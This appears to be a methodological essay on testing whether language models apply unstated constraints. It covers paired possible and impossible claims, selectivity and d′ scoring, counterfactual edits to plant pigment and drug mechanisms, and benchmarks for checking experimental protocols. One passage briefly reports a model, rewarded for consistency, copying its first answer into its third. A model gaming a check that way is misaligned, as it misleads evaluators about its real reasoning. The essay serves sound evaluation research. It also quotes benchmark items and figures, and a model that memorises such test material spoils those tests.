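Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how to get to a car wash. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result, the model answered "drive" in 17 of 20 trials, up from none. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Writing down the goal probably helped the model account for the need to bring the car. But Jo did not test an errand that doesn't need the car, so the instructions may also have made the model favour driving in general.

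The benefit also shrank in longer prompts. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two versions of a real product's much longer prompt, they worked in 0 of 20 trials and 6 of 20 trials. One response first recommended walking, then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of every CORE-100 scenario. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions for success, or break the goal into steps. After correction for multiple tests, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps. The *p*-value for this gain was 0.0032, which the correction multiplied by 12 to give 0.038, just under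 the usual threshold of 0.05.

Listing conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when the constraint applied, but the model acted on the constraint 5 percentage points more often when it was absent. Under a fourth prompt, models had to imagine that the most prominent resource was unavailable. This lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Almost all of the drop came from errors in scenarios without the constraint, which a test using only scenarios with the constraint would have missed. The stricter prompts in Liu and colleagues' experiment likewise moved a model along a single ROC curve, trading one type of error for the other.

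The answer format may have made the prompts less effective. It put the choice on the first line of the response, so a model that does no private reasoning would choose before listing any conditions. The small effects therefore don't rule out larger gains when a model can reason before answering.

A single score that mixes the two kinds of item can also mislead. On HOB, telling Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%, but on the prompts where the constraint applied, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

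### Graders that know the constraint

If the answers are free text, a tester may need another language model to grade them. Li and colleagues checked this step by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose choices they already knew. When the grader saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. When they also gave it the constraint from the original scenario, it graded 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong on edited versions where that constraint no longer applied.

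In the car wash example, this would mean telling the grader that washing a car requires the car, then asking it to grade advice about buying a gift card. The grader's errors would look like over-rejection by the model under test. A tester should use a program to read verdicts where possible, and otherwise give the grader only the answer key for the version being graded.

Grading may also explain why CORE-100's results conflict with those of a companion study. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used an earlier version of the 100 scenarios and a single language-model grader. It reports that four prompting strategies widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by 0.42 to 0.48 on average. In CORE-100, where a program read the choices, the changes were mostly a few hundredths. The companion study also reports that four models with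 extended reasoning got at most 22% of the constraint-free versions right. A grader that penalized any mention of the requirement would produce both results, because most of the responses mentioned it. Other differences between the studies may have contributed, but I would not rely on these figures until someone has rescored the answers.

### Tests without possible counterparts

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied what they call salience bias, the tendency to follow prominent details and overlook a basic requirement. They wrote 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite a calculation. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognizing the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5.

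These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail. They also report no matched possible requests. Instructions to first check feasibility raised the scores considerably, but they might also make a model object to possible requests, such as carrying water in a ladle. Claude Opus 4.7's 54.8% is comparable to *p*ₐ in CORE-100, but nothing in the study corresponds to *p*ᵣ.

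*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also lacks paired questions. Eight models averaged 40% on five questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street. The benchmark has no version of the rental car question in which walking is the right answer.

### A beet and a carnation

For scientific claims, *p*ₐ becomes the share of impossible claims that a model rejects, and *p*ᵣ becomes the share of matched possible claims that it rejects. For example, the impossible claim "The red of this beet comes from anthocyanins" can be paired with the possible claim "The red of this carnation comes from anthocyanins". Both plants belong to the order Caryophyllales, but the carnation's family makes anthocyanins and the beet's does not. A model that rejects anthocyanins throughout the order will therefore wrongly reject the possible claim.

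The tester should ask whether each claim could be true of an unmodified plant. If the question were whether the claim is true, a model could lose marks for correctly answering that a possible claim is false.

The pair has a weakness, because text about anthocyanins is often about flowers. A model could accept the carnation claim just because the words go together. Adding the same two claims about betalains helps:

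| | Anthocyanins | Betalains |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Impossible | Possible |
| Carnation | Possible | Impossible |

Each plant and each pigment now appears in one impossible and one possible claim. A model that rejects every claim about anthocyanins, or accepts every claim about carnations, has a selectivity of zero over the four claims. The carnation–betalain claim needs its own written constraint because it depends on the other pathway.

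A model that has memorized which pigment each plant contains will still get all four right, so the pairs reveal when a model rejects claims indiscriminately, but not when it answers from recall.

### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a tester has 100 such pairs, and two models judge every claim once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible claims rejected | 90 | 70 |
| Possible claims rejected | 60 | 10 |
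| Selectivity | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| *d*′ | 1.03 | 1.81 |

Model A looks better if the tester counts only impossible claims, but Model B is far better at telling the two kinds apart. The last row, *d*′ (read "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which treats a verdict as a score compared with a cut-off. It assumes that the scores for impossible and possible claims follow two normal curves of equal width, and measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

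$$d' = z(\text{share of impossible claims rejected}) - z(\text{share of possible claims rejected})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. This gives 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 for Model A and 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.81 for Model B, with the differences calculated before rounding.

If the assumptions hold, moving the cut-off changes selectivity but not *d*′, so Model A could improve its selectivity by becoming less strict. At its best cut-off, it would reject about 70% of impossible claims and 30% of possible ones, for a selectivity of 0.39. Model B's selectivity is 0.60, so excessive strictness explains only part of Model A's lower selectivity.

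The two measures can rank closely matched models differently. In CORE-100, GPT-OSS-120B has a higher selectivity than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher *d*′ when calculated from the overall rates (1.89 against 1.86). I would report selectivity first because it describes the verdicts a user gets. It also stays finite when a model rejects every impossible claim, whereas *d*′ needs a correction in that case.

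The totals don't show how a model handled each pair. Model B's verdicts might break down like this:

| | Possible claim accepted | Possible claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible claim rejected | 62 (selective) | 8 (both rejected) |
| Impossible claim accepted | 28 (both accepted) | 2 (reversed) |

Most of its failures come from accepting both claims. A model that was selective on 60 pairs and rejected both claims in the other 40 would have the same selectivity but the opposite fault. Models tested on CORE-100 differ in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 made only one kind of error. In 19 scenarios, it usually acted on the constraint in both versions. GPT-OSS-120B also did this in 19 scenarios, but in another 14 it usually missed the constraint in both versions.

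The number of reversed pairs is a rough estimate of how many selective pairs are lucky guesses, because a model that guesses at random on each claim is as likely to reverse a pair as to get it right. Model B reversed two pairs, so about two of its 62 selective pairs may be luck. Selectivity allows for this by subtracting the reversed pairs, which gives Model B a score of (62 − 2)/100 = 0.60.

To find the margin of error, score each selective pair +1, each reversed pair −1 and every other pair 0. The average is the selectivity. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average, so the standard error is

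$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 - 0.60^2}{100}} \approx 0.053$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about 0.60 ± 0.10. Halving that margin would take four times as many pairs, or 400.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the tester wrote five pairs for each of 20 constraints, a model that misunderstands one constraint may fail all five. In the worst case there are only 20 independent results, and the margin grows to about ±0.23. Repeated runs of the same pair don't add independent results. A tester can allow for this dependence by resampling whole constraints, with all their pairs and runs, when estimating the interval.

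### From everyday errands to scientific claims

It is fair to object that advice about errands is weak evidence about how models handle science. The rates in CORE-100 certainly don't transfer, and its two errors are not equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, but someone who drives there for a gift card still gets the card, so some of GPT-5.4's 31% may be harmless caution. In science, however, rejecting a possible claim is a plain mistake, as is raising a false alarm about a valid laboratory protocol.

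Another difference is that the model may not know the relevant fact. Almost any model can explain that a car wash needs a car, but it may never have learned which enzyme a beet lacks. The tester should add a check of whether the model knows each constraint. Suppose Model B fails this check for 20 of the 28 pairs in which it accepted both claims, and passes it for all the other pairs. Its selectivity on the constraints it knows is then 60/80 = 0.75. The tester should report both this figure and the selectivity over all pairs, because a user who relies on the model's verdict can be misled either by a model that doesn't know a constraint or by one that knows it but fails to apply it.

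The scoring method doesn't depend on the subject, but specialists in the relevant field would have to validate the pairs. CORE-100's raters could rely on everyday knowledge, but agreement among people without training in plant biochemistry would not establish that a pigment claim is impossible. The specialists should give a reason with each verdict, so that the tester can check the reason against the written constraint, and they should be free to answer "it depends".

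As in CORE-100, no judge should see both claims in a pair. With three specialists for each claim, 100 pairs would need six people judging 100 claims each, or 50 hours of work in total at five minutes per claim. If all three must agree with the answer key on both claims, a pair would pass by guessing one time in 64. Shared mistakes are a bigger danger, since specialists may have read the same outdated review, so the tester should also ask them what evidence would change their verdict.

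Some pairs will fail however well the tester words them. Li and colleagues dropped a scenario about pool chlorination because household bleach can chlorinate a pool. A claim that a plant without the *TT19* gene cannot make anthocyanins would fail for a similar reason, since grasses make them with a different enzyme. A separate group of specialists should provide the human score for comparison, because those who chose the pairs will naturally agree with the answer key.

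## Changing the mechanism and asking again

A model can pass the beet and carnation pairs from memory. A counterfactual edit prevents this. The tester states a change to the mechanism, keeps the claim the same, and checks whether the model changes its verdict exactly when the new mechanism requires it.

### Six versions of a beet

The claim "This root could contain enough anthocyanin to colour it red" is false for an ordinary beet because of two defects. The plant has no arGST, the enzyme for step 3, and its altered MYB protein does not switch on the late genes, DFR and ANS. A tester can repair both defects, repair one, or change something else, and tell the model that the plant is otherwise an ordinary beet.

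| Change to the beet | Right verdict | What the wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | The model does not know the constraint or does not use it |
| Working arGST, plus a regulator that switches on the late genes | Possible | The model repeats a fact about beets or a rule about betalain plants |
| Working arGST only | Impossible | The model treats one repair as enough, or does not know that the late genes are off |
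| Regulator only | Impossible | The model takes "switched on" to mean "complete" |
| A different version of a leaf-shape gene | Impossible | The model accepts the claim whenever someone has engineered the plant |
| Betalain production blocked | Impossible | The model thinks that betalains suppress anthocyanins |

The "regulator only" version has a precedent in work by Sakuta and colleagues, whose cactus petals stayed yellow until they added the petunia arGST gene. The last version catches the mistake of taking "mutual exclusion" to mean that blocking one pigment is enough to produce the other, even though the enzyme needed to make it is still missing.

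Because five of the six right verdicts are "impossible", the tester should calculate selectivity or add edits that work in the other direction. For example, a carnation can't colour its petals with anthocyanins if it loses its arGST and has no substitute, but it still can if a leaf-shape gene is altered.

A model may also give a wrong verdict because it misread the edit or doubts that the inserted genes work. A separate question, such as "Does this root have a working arGST?", shows whether the model has taken in the change. That check comes from an early study of arithmetic, chess and other tasks with altered rules.

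### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well on and changed one background condition in each. For example, they swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess, and numbered the items in a Python list from 1 instead of 0. The procedure for solving each task stayed the same, but the right answers changed.

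Addition is the clearest case. The sum 25 + 17 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9, where 5 + 7 makes one nine to carry and leaves three. Anyone who understands carrying can do both. When told to work step by step, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

To check whether GPT-4 understood base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it which number follows a given one in that base, which also requires carrying at the right point. It answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding the base explains only part of the drop. Accuracy was also higher in more common bases. It was 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 56.5% in base 11.

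But GPT-4 did more than recite. Sixteen worked examples raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4%, and models usually did better than chance across the altered tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that models both reason and recite, in varying proportions. They also warn that an altered task can be harder in itself. For example, a musician asked for a note of a familiar tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then need an extra step to transpose it.

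### Premises that contradict stored knowledge

Base 9 is unusual, but it doesn't contradict anything a model has learned. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied premises that do contradict learned facts. To answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If the premise instead moves New York to Canada, the model should ignore it because it doesn't affect the answer.

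GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, each preceded by a premise. When the premise repeated information the models had already learned, accuracy was 90% to 100%. When it added a new link, such as rain causing a boy to eat vegetables, accuracy was 60% to 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. When it was irrelevant, accuracy was high again, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

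Some of the errors may come from ambiguous questions. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The expected reasoning is that rain expands deserts, and larger deserts favor cacti. A sensible person could object that too much rain still rots a cactus, because the prompt doesn't say whether the premise replaces everything else known about rain. A prompt that changes a mechanism should specify what the change replaces and what stays the same.

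Yamin and colleagues describe two opposite failures, ignoring the premise and applying it where it is irrelevant. The commercial models mostly ignored it. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on invented facts, then trained them further on counterfactual questions. These models quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned and never did well when it was irrelevant. When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. The small models therefore failed because of how they were trained, not because of a limit on what such a network can represent.

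### Drug mechanisms as graphs

The largest test of this kind on scientific mechanisms, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025), starts from DrugMechDB, a hand-curated database of how drugs act on diseases. The database represents each of 4,664 drug–disease pairs as a directed graph whose points are the drug, the proteins and processes it affects, and the disease. Arrows between the points carry labels such as "decreases activity of", and every path starts at the drug and ends at the disease.

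To see how a verdict follows from such a graph, take a simple chain in which a drug reduces protein A, A increases protein B, and B increases the disease. Write − for "reduces" and + for "increases", and multiply the signs along the chain:

$$(-)(+)(+) = -$$

The drug reduces the disease. If A now reduces B, the product of the signs becomes (−)(−)(+) = +, so the drug makes the disease worse. If A no longer affects B, the drug has no effect on the disease unless it acts through another route.

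Mohan and Karaletsos built 6,000 questions from three kinds of edit:

- **Added links** join the mechanism of one drug to that of another disease. In one example, a new link from a protein that acamprosate acts on makes the drug a possible treatment for high blood pressure. In the controls, the new link has the opposite direction of effect, so the drug and the disease are connected but the drug does not help.
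- **Deleted links** disable a step that the drug cannot do without, according to the database. In the controls, the disabled interaction leads to a random protein outside the mechanism, so the drug should work as before.
- **Inverted links** reverse the effect of a necessary step. The controls again involve an unrelated protein.

When a link was added, the model had to either describe a mechanism by which the drug could treat the disease or say that there was none. For the other two changes, it chose among four answers: the drug works as before, one of several routes is blocked, the drug is fully blocked, or the drug could make the disease worse.

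Half the edits are "surface" edits, which change a link that starts at the drug named in the question. The other half are "deep" edits, which change a link further along the chain. Each question has an open version, in which the model has to recall the mechanism, and a closed version, in which the prompt supplies it.

The prompts present each edit as an observation in patients taking an experimental drug. Drugs do change how proteins interact, so edits presented this way don't contradict biology. Similarly, a pigment test can describe an engineered beet instead of supposing that ordinary beets are different.

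### What the models got right

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers in the open version, then in the closed version. The OpenAI figures are averages of five runs, and the Qwen figures come from one run.

| Edit | GPT-4o | o3 | o3-mini | o4-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, surface | 81.2 → 99.5 | 98.7 → 100 | 96.2 → 100 | 97.3 → 99.9 | 95.5 → 98.7 |
| Added, deep | 47.8 → 82.2 | 98.4 → 100 | 91.1 → 98.5 | 96.1 → 99.9 | 86.0 → 98.2 |
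| Added, surface, control | 92.7 → 92.3 | 69.0 → 90.8 | 90.3 → 99.7 | 84.4 → 96.7 | 89.2 → 99.2 |
| Added, deep, control | 44.1 → 21.7 | 62.7 → 91.2 | 53.6 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 97.3 | 64.8 → 92.0 |
| Deleted, surface | 88.3 → 100 | 91.8 → 100 | 98.5 → 100 | 95.5 → 99.9 | 95.2 → 100 |
| Deleted, deep | 20.6 → 93.0 | 14.6 → 95.7 | 28.3 → 85.0 | 23.0 → 93.0 | 25.6 → 84.4 |
| Deleted, surface, control | 88.6 → 98.5 | 82.4 → 97.5 | 39.2 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 99.2 | 88.8 → 96.8 |
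| Deleted, deep, control | 68.3 → 87.3 | 62.6 → 90.3 | 40.4 → 93.4 | 75.8 → 94.6 | 70.8 → 85.2 |
| Inverted, surface | 15.1 → 93.8 | 78.8 → 100 | 63.2 → 97.7 | 70.6 → 99.3 | 76.4 → 100 |
| Inverted, deep | 10.1 → 72.2 | 32.6 → 87.6 | 16.7 → 60.5 | 30.6 → 88.8 | 56.4 → 83.6 |
| Inverted, surface, control | 88.1 → 97.8 | 84.2 → 96.5 | 61.1 → 98.0 | 92.2 → 99.0 | 82.8 → 92.8 |
| Inverted, deep, control | 83.7 → 93.6 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 74.1 → 97.0 | 90.0 → 95.7 | 91.2 → 89.6 |

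Averaged over all edits, the models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 77% in the open version and from 86% to 97% in the closed one. Deep edits were harder than surface edits for every model in both versions. o4-mini averaged 89% on surface edits and 64% on deep edits in the open version, and 99% and 95% in the closed one.

Without the controls, the results would not have shown one of GPT-4o's failures. Given the mechanisms and a deep added link, GPT-4o described a treatment mechanism in 82.2% of cases where one existed and in 78.3% of controls, where the link had the wrong direction. Its selectivity was only 0.04, compared with 0.97 for o4-mini on the same edits. GPT-4o seems to have checked that the drug and the disease were connected without working out the direction of the effect. It rejected 92.3% of the controls when the added link started at the drug, so it could take direction into account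 when the edit was easy to see.

All five models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. *PertReason* (2026) makes a finer open–closed comparison. It tests models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on how disturbing a gene changes the activity of other genes. The questions come with no pathway, a pathway chosen for the cell's state, or a reference pathway. The pathway chosen for the cell's state may not support the observed result, much like what a researcher finds in a database. The reference pathway is consistent with the result by design, so it can reveal part of the answer.

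### Why deep links and the open version are harder

If the prompt's edit is that a drug no longer acts on its target, a model hardly needs the rest of the mechanism to conclude that the drug won't work. If the edit is that protein A no longer affects protein B, the model must first establish that both proteins are on the drug's route to the disease. It can find them in the supplied graph in the closed version, but in the open version it has to recall the route, identify where the edit changes it, work out the consequences and consider whether the drug has another route.

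Mohan and Karaletsos examined 2,000 open answers about deleted and inverted links deep in the chain, and 22.2% of the answers were correct. Neither the length of the chain nor the position of the edit was a statistically significant predictor of accuracy, although accuracy appeared to fall as chains got longer.

Recall did fail in some cases. In the controls, models often assumed that the random protein was part of the mechanism. They also failed to replace what they knew with the edited version. For example, the antibiotic ceftriaxone normally reduces the activity of a bacterial protein called PBP2. When told that ceftriaxone increases this activity, o4-mini answered that a higher dose might be needed to inhibit the protein. The model had added the new effect to the normal one instead of replacing it.

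Another part of the open–closed gap comes from the answer key. For deep deleted and inverted links, the models' most common open answer was that only one of several routes was blocked, which the key counts as wrong. Mohan and Karaletsos looked up some of these answers and found that at least one was right, because the drug had a second route that the database did not list. If "partly blocked" also counts as correct, o3's accuracy on deep deleted links rises from 14.6% to 85.0%. Its true accuracy lies between these figures, a range too wide to be very useful.

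This problem affects the closed results much less because the prompt supplies the mechanism that the answer key is based on. Deep edits are still harder in the closed version, by 4 to 16 percentage points for deleted links and 10 to 37 for inverted ones. Scores for added links have a different weakness, since any proposed mechanism counted as correct. For deep added links in the open version, 28% of o4-mini's proposed mechanisms shared no intermediate step with the reference. Some of these may be valid alternatives, but the accuracy figure cannot show how many.

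An open pigment test needs an answer key that allows for other routes, or it will penalize the models that know the most biology.

### What invented names change

A tester can avoid conflicts with stored knowledge by describing an unnamed or invented plant. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how such a change affects ordinary reading and reasoning. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. The replacements had to keep the text coherent. For example, if the original text reported 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

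All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points (7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a text in some way other than by letting them recall the answer.

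As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had changed, then partly recovered. A text that mixes real and invented facts can apparently be harder for a model than one in which everything is invented. A description of a beet with a changed mechanism is such a mixture, unlike a description of an unnamed plant.

A tester who compares the two versions should therefore expect unfamiliarity alone to lower accuracy by a few points. Each version needs a possible claim matched to its impossible one, so that a general loss of accuracy isn't mistaken for a failure to use the mechanism. More reasoning doesn't reliably remove the loss from unfamiliarity. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its accuracy on both real and invented texts, but the gap between them remained.

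### Following the consequences

A verdict tests only the conclusion of a model's reasoning. In *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the models instead wrote free-form answers to 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so a language model split each response into claims, graphed the causal links between them and checked whether the text supported each link. It also scored the response against a list of requirements written for that question.

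GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the two scores, at 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. Among weak responses, defined as those scoring below 60, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported causal step. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and between 60% and 70% of those from the other five models. Fewer weak responses drifted away from the premise: 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the others.

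The link score measures whether the response supports its own causal steps, which it can do while getting the science wrong. Grading can be stricter for pigments because the steps are known. A grader can check whether the explanation for the fully repaired beet mentions both the enzyme and its regulation, and whether the explanation for the half-repaired beet identifies the remaining defect.

### Undoing the change

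Writing an answer key for every edit takes work. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check that doesn't need one, which they call double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match, since the third question should be equivalent to the first.

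On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the six small open models tested were accurate more often than they were consistent. On questions about short computer programs, the opposite was generally true. The researchers then had the models repeat the procedure until the first and last answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on altered mathematics problems, but it helped only the Llama models on altered programming questions.

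For a test of mechanisms, the measure has a serious gap. Apply it to an ordinary beet, a fully repaired beet, and a beet from which someone has removed the repairs. A model that traces the pathway rejects the claim, accepts it and rejects it again. A model that knows only that beets contain betalains rejects it three times and is just as consistent. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three verdicts, an edit that ought to matter requires

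$$y_1 = y_3 \quad\text{and}\quad y_2 \neq y_1$$

The second condition brings back a small answer key, since someone has to know which edits ought to matter.

The three answers should also come from separate conversations. The standard version puts them in one response, so a model can copy its first answer into the third. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a model for consistency and trained it for too long.

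### Stating the rule as code

Models might also fail on an edited mechanism because its wording leads them to rely on the usual facts. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Code over Words* using *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules. A wall normally blocks the way, but under a different rule the player can walk through it or play as it.

The researchers compared the probability of a next word that fits the current rule with that of a word that fits the usual meaning:

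$$\Delta P = P(\text{fits the rule}) - P(\text{fits the usual meaning})$$

For Llama-3-70B, the difference was −0.18 when the prompt described the rules in words and +0.29 when it gave them as program code. With words, the difference was less negative for the smaller Llama-3-8B, so the larger model favored the usual meaning more strongly.

Larger models aren't necessarily worse at the game. On levels whose rules contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-72B solved 6.7% by choosing moves directly, while the 7B version solved 2.2%. When the models instead wrote a program to solve each level, the 72B version solved 53.3% and the 7B version 11.1%.

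Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves directly, solved 57.8% of levels with familiar rules and 13.3% of levels with contradictory ones. People's success rate also fell, from 95.6% to 82.2%, so the contradictory levels are probably somewhat harder, but not by enough to account for Claude's drop. Xu and colleagues then trained a 7B model on about 600 pairs of examples in which the same layout had contradictory rules. The model wrote code for the current rules, and an ordinary search program chose the moves. Together they solved 75.6% of the contradictory levels, partly because of the search program and the model's practice on the same game.

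A pigment edit can take the same form, with one line of code that sets `red_possible` to true only if `late_genes_on` and `step3_enzyme` are both true. A model that handles this line but fails on the same edit in words can combine the conditions but has trouble identifying them from the wording. Because the code states the rule, success with it does not show that the model would have thought of the rule unaided.

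### What a failed or passed edit can prove

The main objection to counterfactual edits is that they may measure the wrong ability. Scientists mostly need models to reason from facts. A model could do that well and still struggle to suppose that a fact is false, just as a person can be good at ordinary addition and slow in base 9. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models are trained to stay consistent with known facts, which would make them resist false premises, and that resistance is often welcome. On this view, a model that rejects the claim about the repaired beet may still understand the pathway.

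Conversely, a model may pass only because the prompt supplies the mechanism. If the prompt says that a plant without enzyme K cannot make anthocyanins, and that this plant has no enzyme K, the model only has to follow an instruction. A user who asks whether anthocyanins colour a beet will not supply the pathway. The drug study suggests that this matters, because models that scored above 90% with the mechanism in the prompt did much worse without it.

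Both arguments are sound, but the first is weaker for biology than for arithmetic. Researchers routinely make mutants and engineered plants, and a model that cannot accept a stated change to an organism will give them bad advice. The evidence also does not show that stored facts cause most failures. In the study by Tighidet and colleagues, wrong answers seldom repeated the real-world fact.

The control that separates the cases uses an unnamed plant, so the model has no stored verdict to override. Both versions of the prompt list the plant's working enzymes, state that the list is complete, and leave out arGST. The closed version also gives the rule for what arGST does. In the open version the model has to supply that rule itself, and a knowledge check in a separate conversation shows whether it can.

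| | Repaired beet, rule stated | Unnamed plant, rule stated | Unnamed plant, rule not stated | Knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons well but cannot set stored facts aside | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Follows a stated rule but does not use it unprompted | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Does not know the rule | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cannot combine the facts | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

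Here, a model is right only if it answers both cases in a matched pair correctly. The unnamed plant is paired with the same plant after arGST is added to its list. The repaired beet is paired with a beet that has only one of its two defects repaired.

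## Checking experimental protocols and chemical reactions

The tests so far gave the model a specific claim to judge. A researcher who asks a model to check an experimental plan doesn't single out a claim. The plan may be a page of sensible equipment, settings and analysis with one step that cannot work. The model has to find that step, identify why it fails and determine whether the failure ruins the experiment.

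### Protocols with one impossible step

*PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 683 expert-written protocols for recording signals from the human body with muscle electrodes, brain electrodes, radar, motion sensors, heart and pulse sensors, or throat microphones. Of these, 232 are labelled valid, 74 are labelled as having a minor issue, and 377 are labelled as having a fatal violation. An experiment with a minor issue would work but is poorly engineered, while one with a fatal violation cannot be carried out as described. Two annotators labelled each protocol independently and agreed on 91.4%, and a senior expert settled the rest.

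Each fatal protocol breaks one of 12 constraints. Six concern the signal and how the equipment digitizes it, two concern the body (a sensor in the wrong place, or a clinically unsafe procedure), and four concern physical and hardware limits such as power and temperature.

The sampling constraint is the most common, with 67 protocols. In the researchers' opening example, a muscle signal has components up to 500 Hz, and a model recommends taking 500 samples per second to "optimize power consumption". The sampling theorem requires more than twice the highest frequency, or over 1,000 samples per second. To see what goes wrong at 500, take a 400 Hz wave. Its *n*th sample is

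$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 400 \cdot \tfrac{n}{500}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi n - 2\pi \cdot 100 \cdot \tfrac{n}{500}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot 100 \cdot \tfrac{n}{500}\right)$$

which is also the *n*th sample of a 100 Hz wave. The recording contains the same numbers in both cases, so no later processing can tell the two waves apart. Engineers call this aliasing.

In another example, a 77 GHz radar has to detect breathing and heartbeat from movements of the chest, but a 5 mm aluminium plate stands in front of it as "shielding". A radio wave in metal weakens by a factor of about 2.7 over each skin depth, which depends on the metal's resistivity *ρ* and magnetic permeability *μ* and on the frequency *f*:

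$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu}} \approx 0.3 \text{ micrometres}$$

The plate is roughly 17,000 skin depths thick, so nothing gets through.

The full radar protocol that Liu and colleagues print is less explicit. It lists "a metal plate" among the wires and pliers, and a later section puts "the 5 mm plate" between the radar and the subject, so a reader has to connect the two to see that the plate is metal. The rest of the protocol, from the filters to the reference sensors, is standard practice. The example is not a typical failure, because the models caught, on average, 93% of the 11 protocols in which a material blocks the radio waves.

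### What the scores measure

The main score is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) with recall (the share of protocols with that label that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A model that labels everything "fatal" is right 55.2% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.552 × 1 / 1.552 = 0.711 for "fatal" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 23.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

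The best result among six models, each tested with four prompting methods, was 53.0, from DeepSeek V4 Flash with a majority vote over three answers. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 52.6 and GPT-5.5 only 38.5. A simple program that looked for words related to the constraints scored 43.0. The researchers tuned its cut-off on the correct labels, which inflated its score, but the result still shows that wording alone provides a good deal of information about the correct labels.

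Macro-F1 also gives the 74 protocols with minor issues as much weight as the 377 with fatal ones. Models did worst on the minor-issues label, so a low score partly reflects difficulty judging how serious a problem is.

Prompting made little difference to the overall score. The table averages the first two measures over all six models, and the last over the four models for which the researchers report it.

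| Prompting method | Fatal protocols called fatal | Macro-F1 | Valid protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.3% | 44.9 | 23.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.6% | 44.4 | 24.9% |
| Majority of three answers | 62.2% | 46.6 | 20.9% |
| Report from a checking program | 53.6% | 45.2 | 14.4% |

The checking program tested the constraints it could calculate, such as whether the sampling rate was high enough, and added its findings to the prompt. Models then flagged fewer valid protocols but also caught fewer with fatal flaws. One possible reason is that they took a report with no errors as evidence that the protocol also met constraints the program could not fully check, such as noise and temperature.

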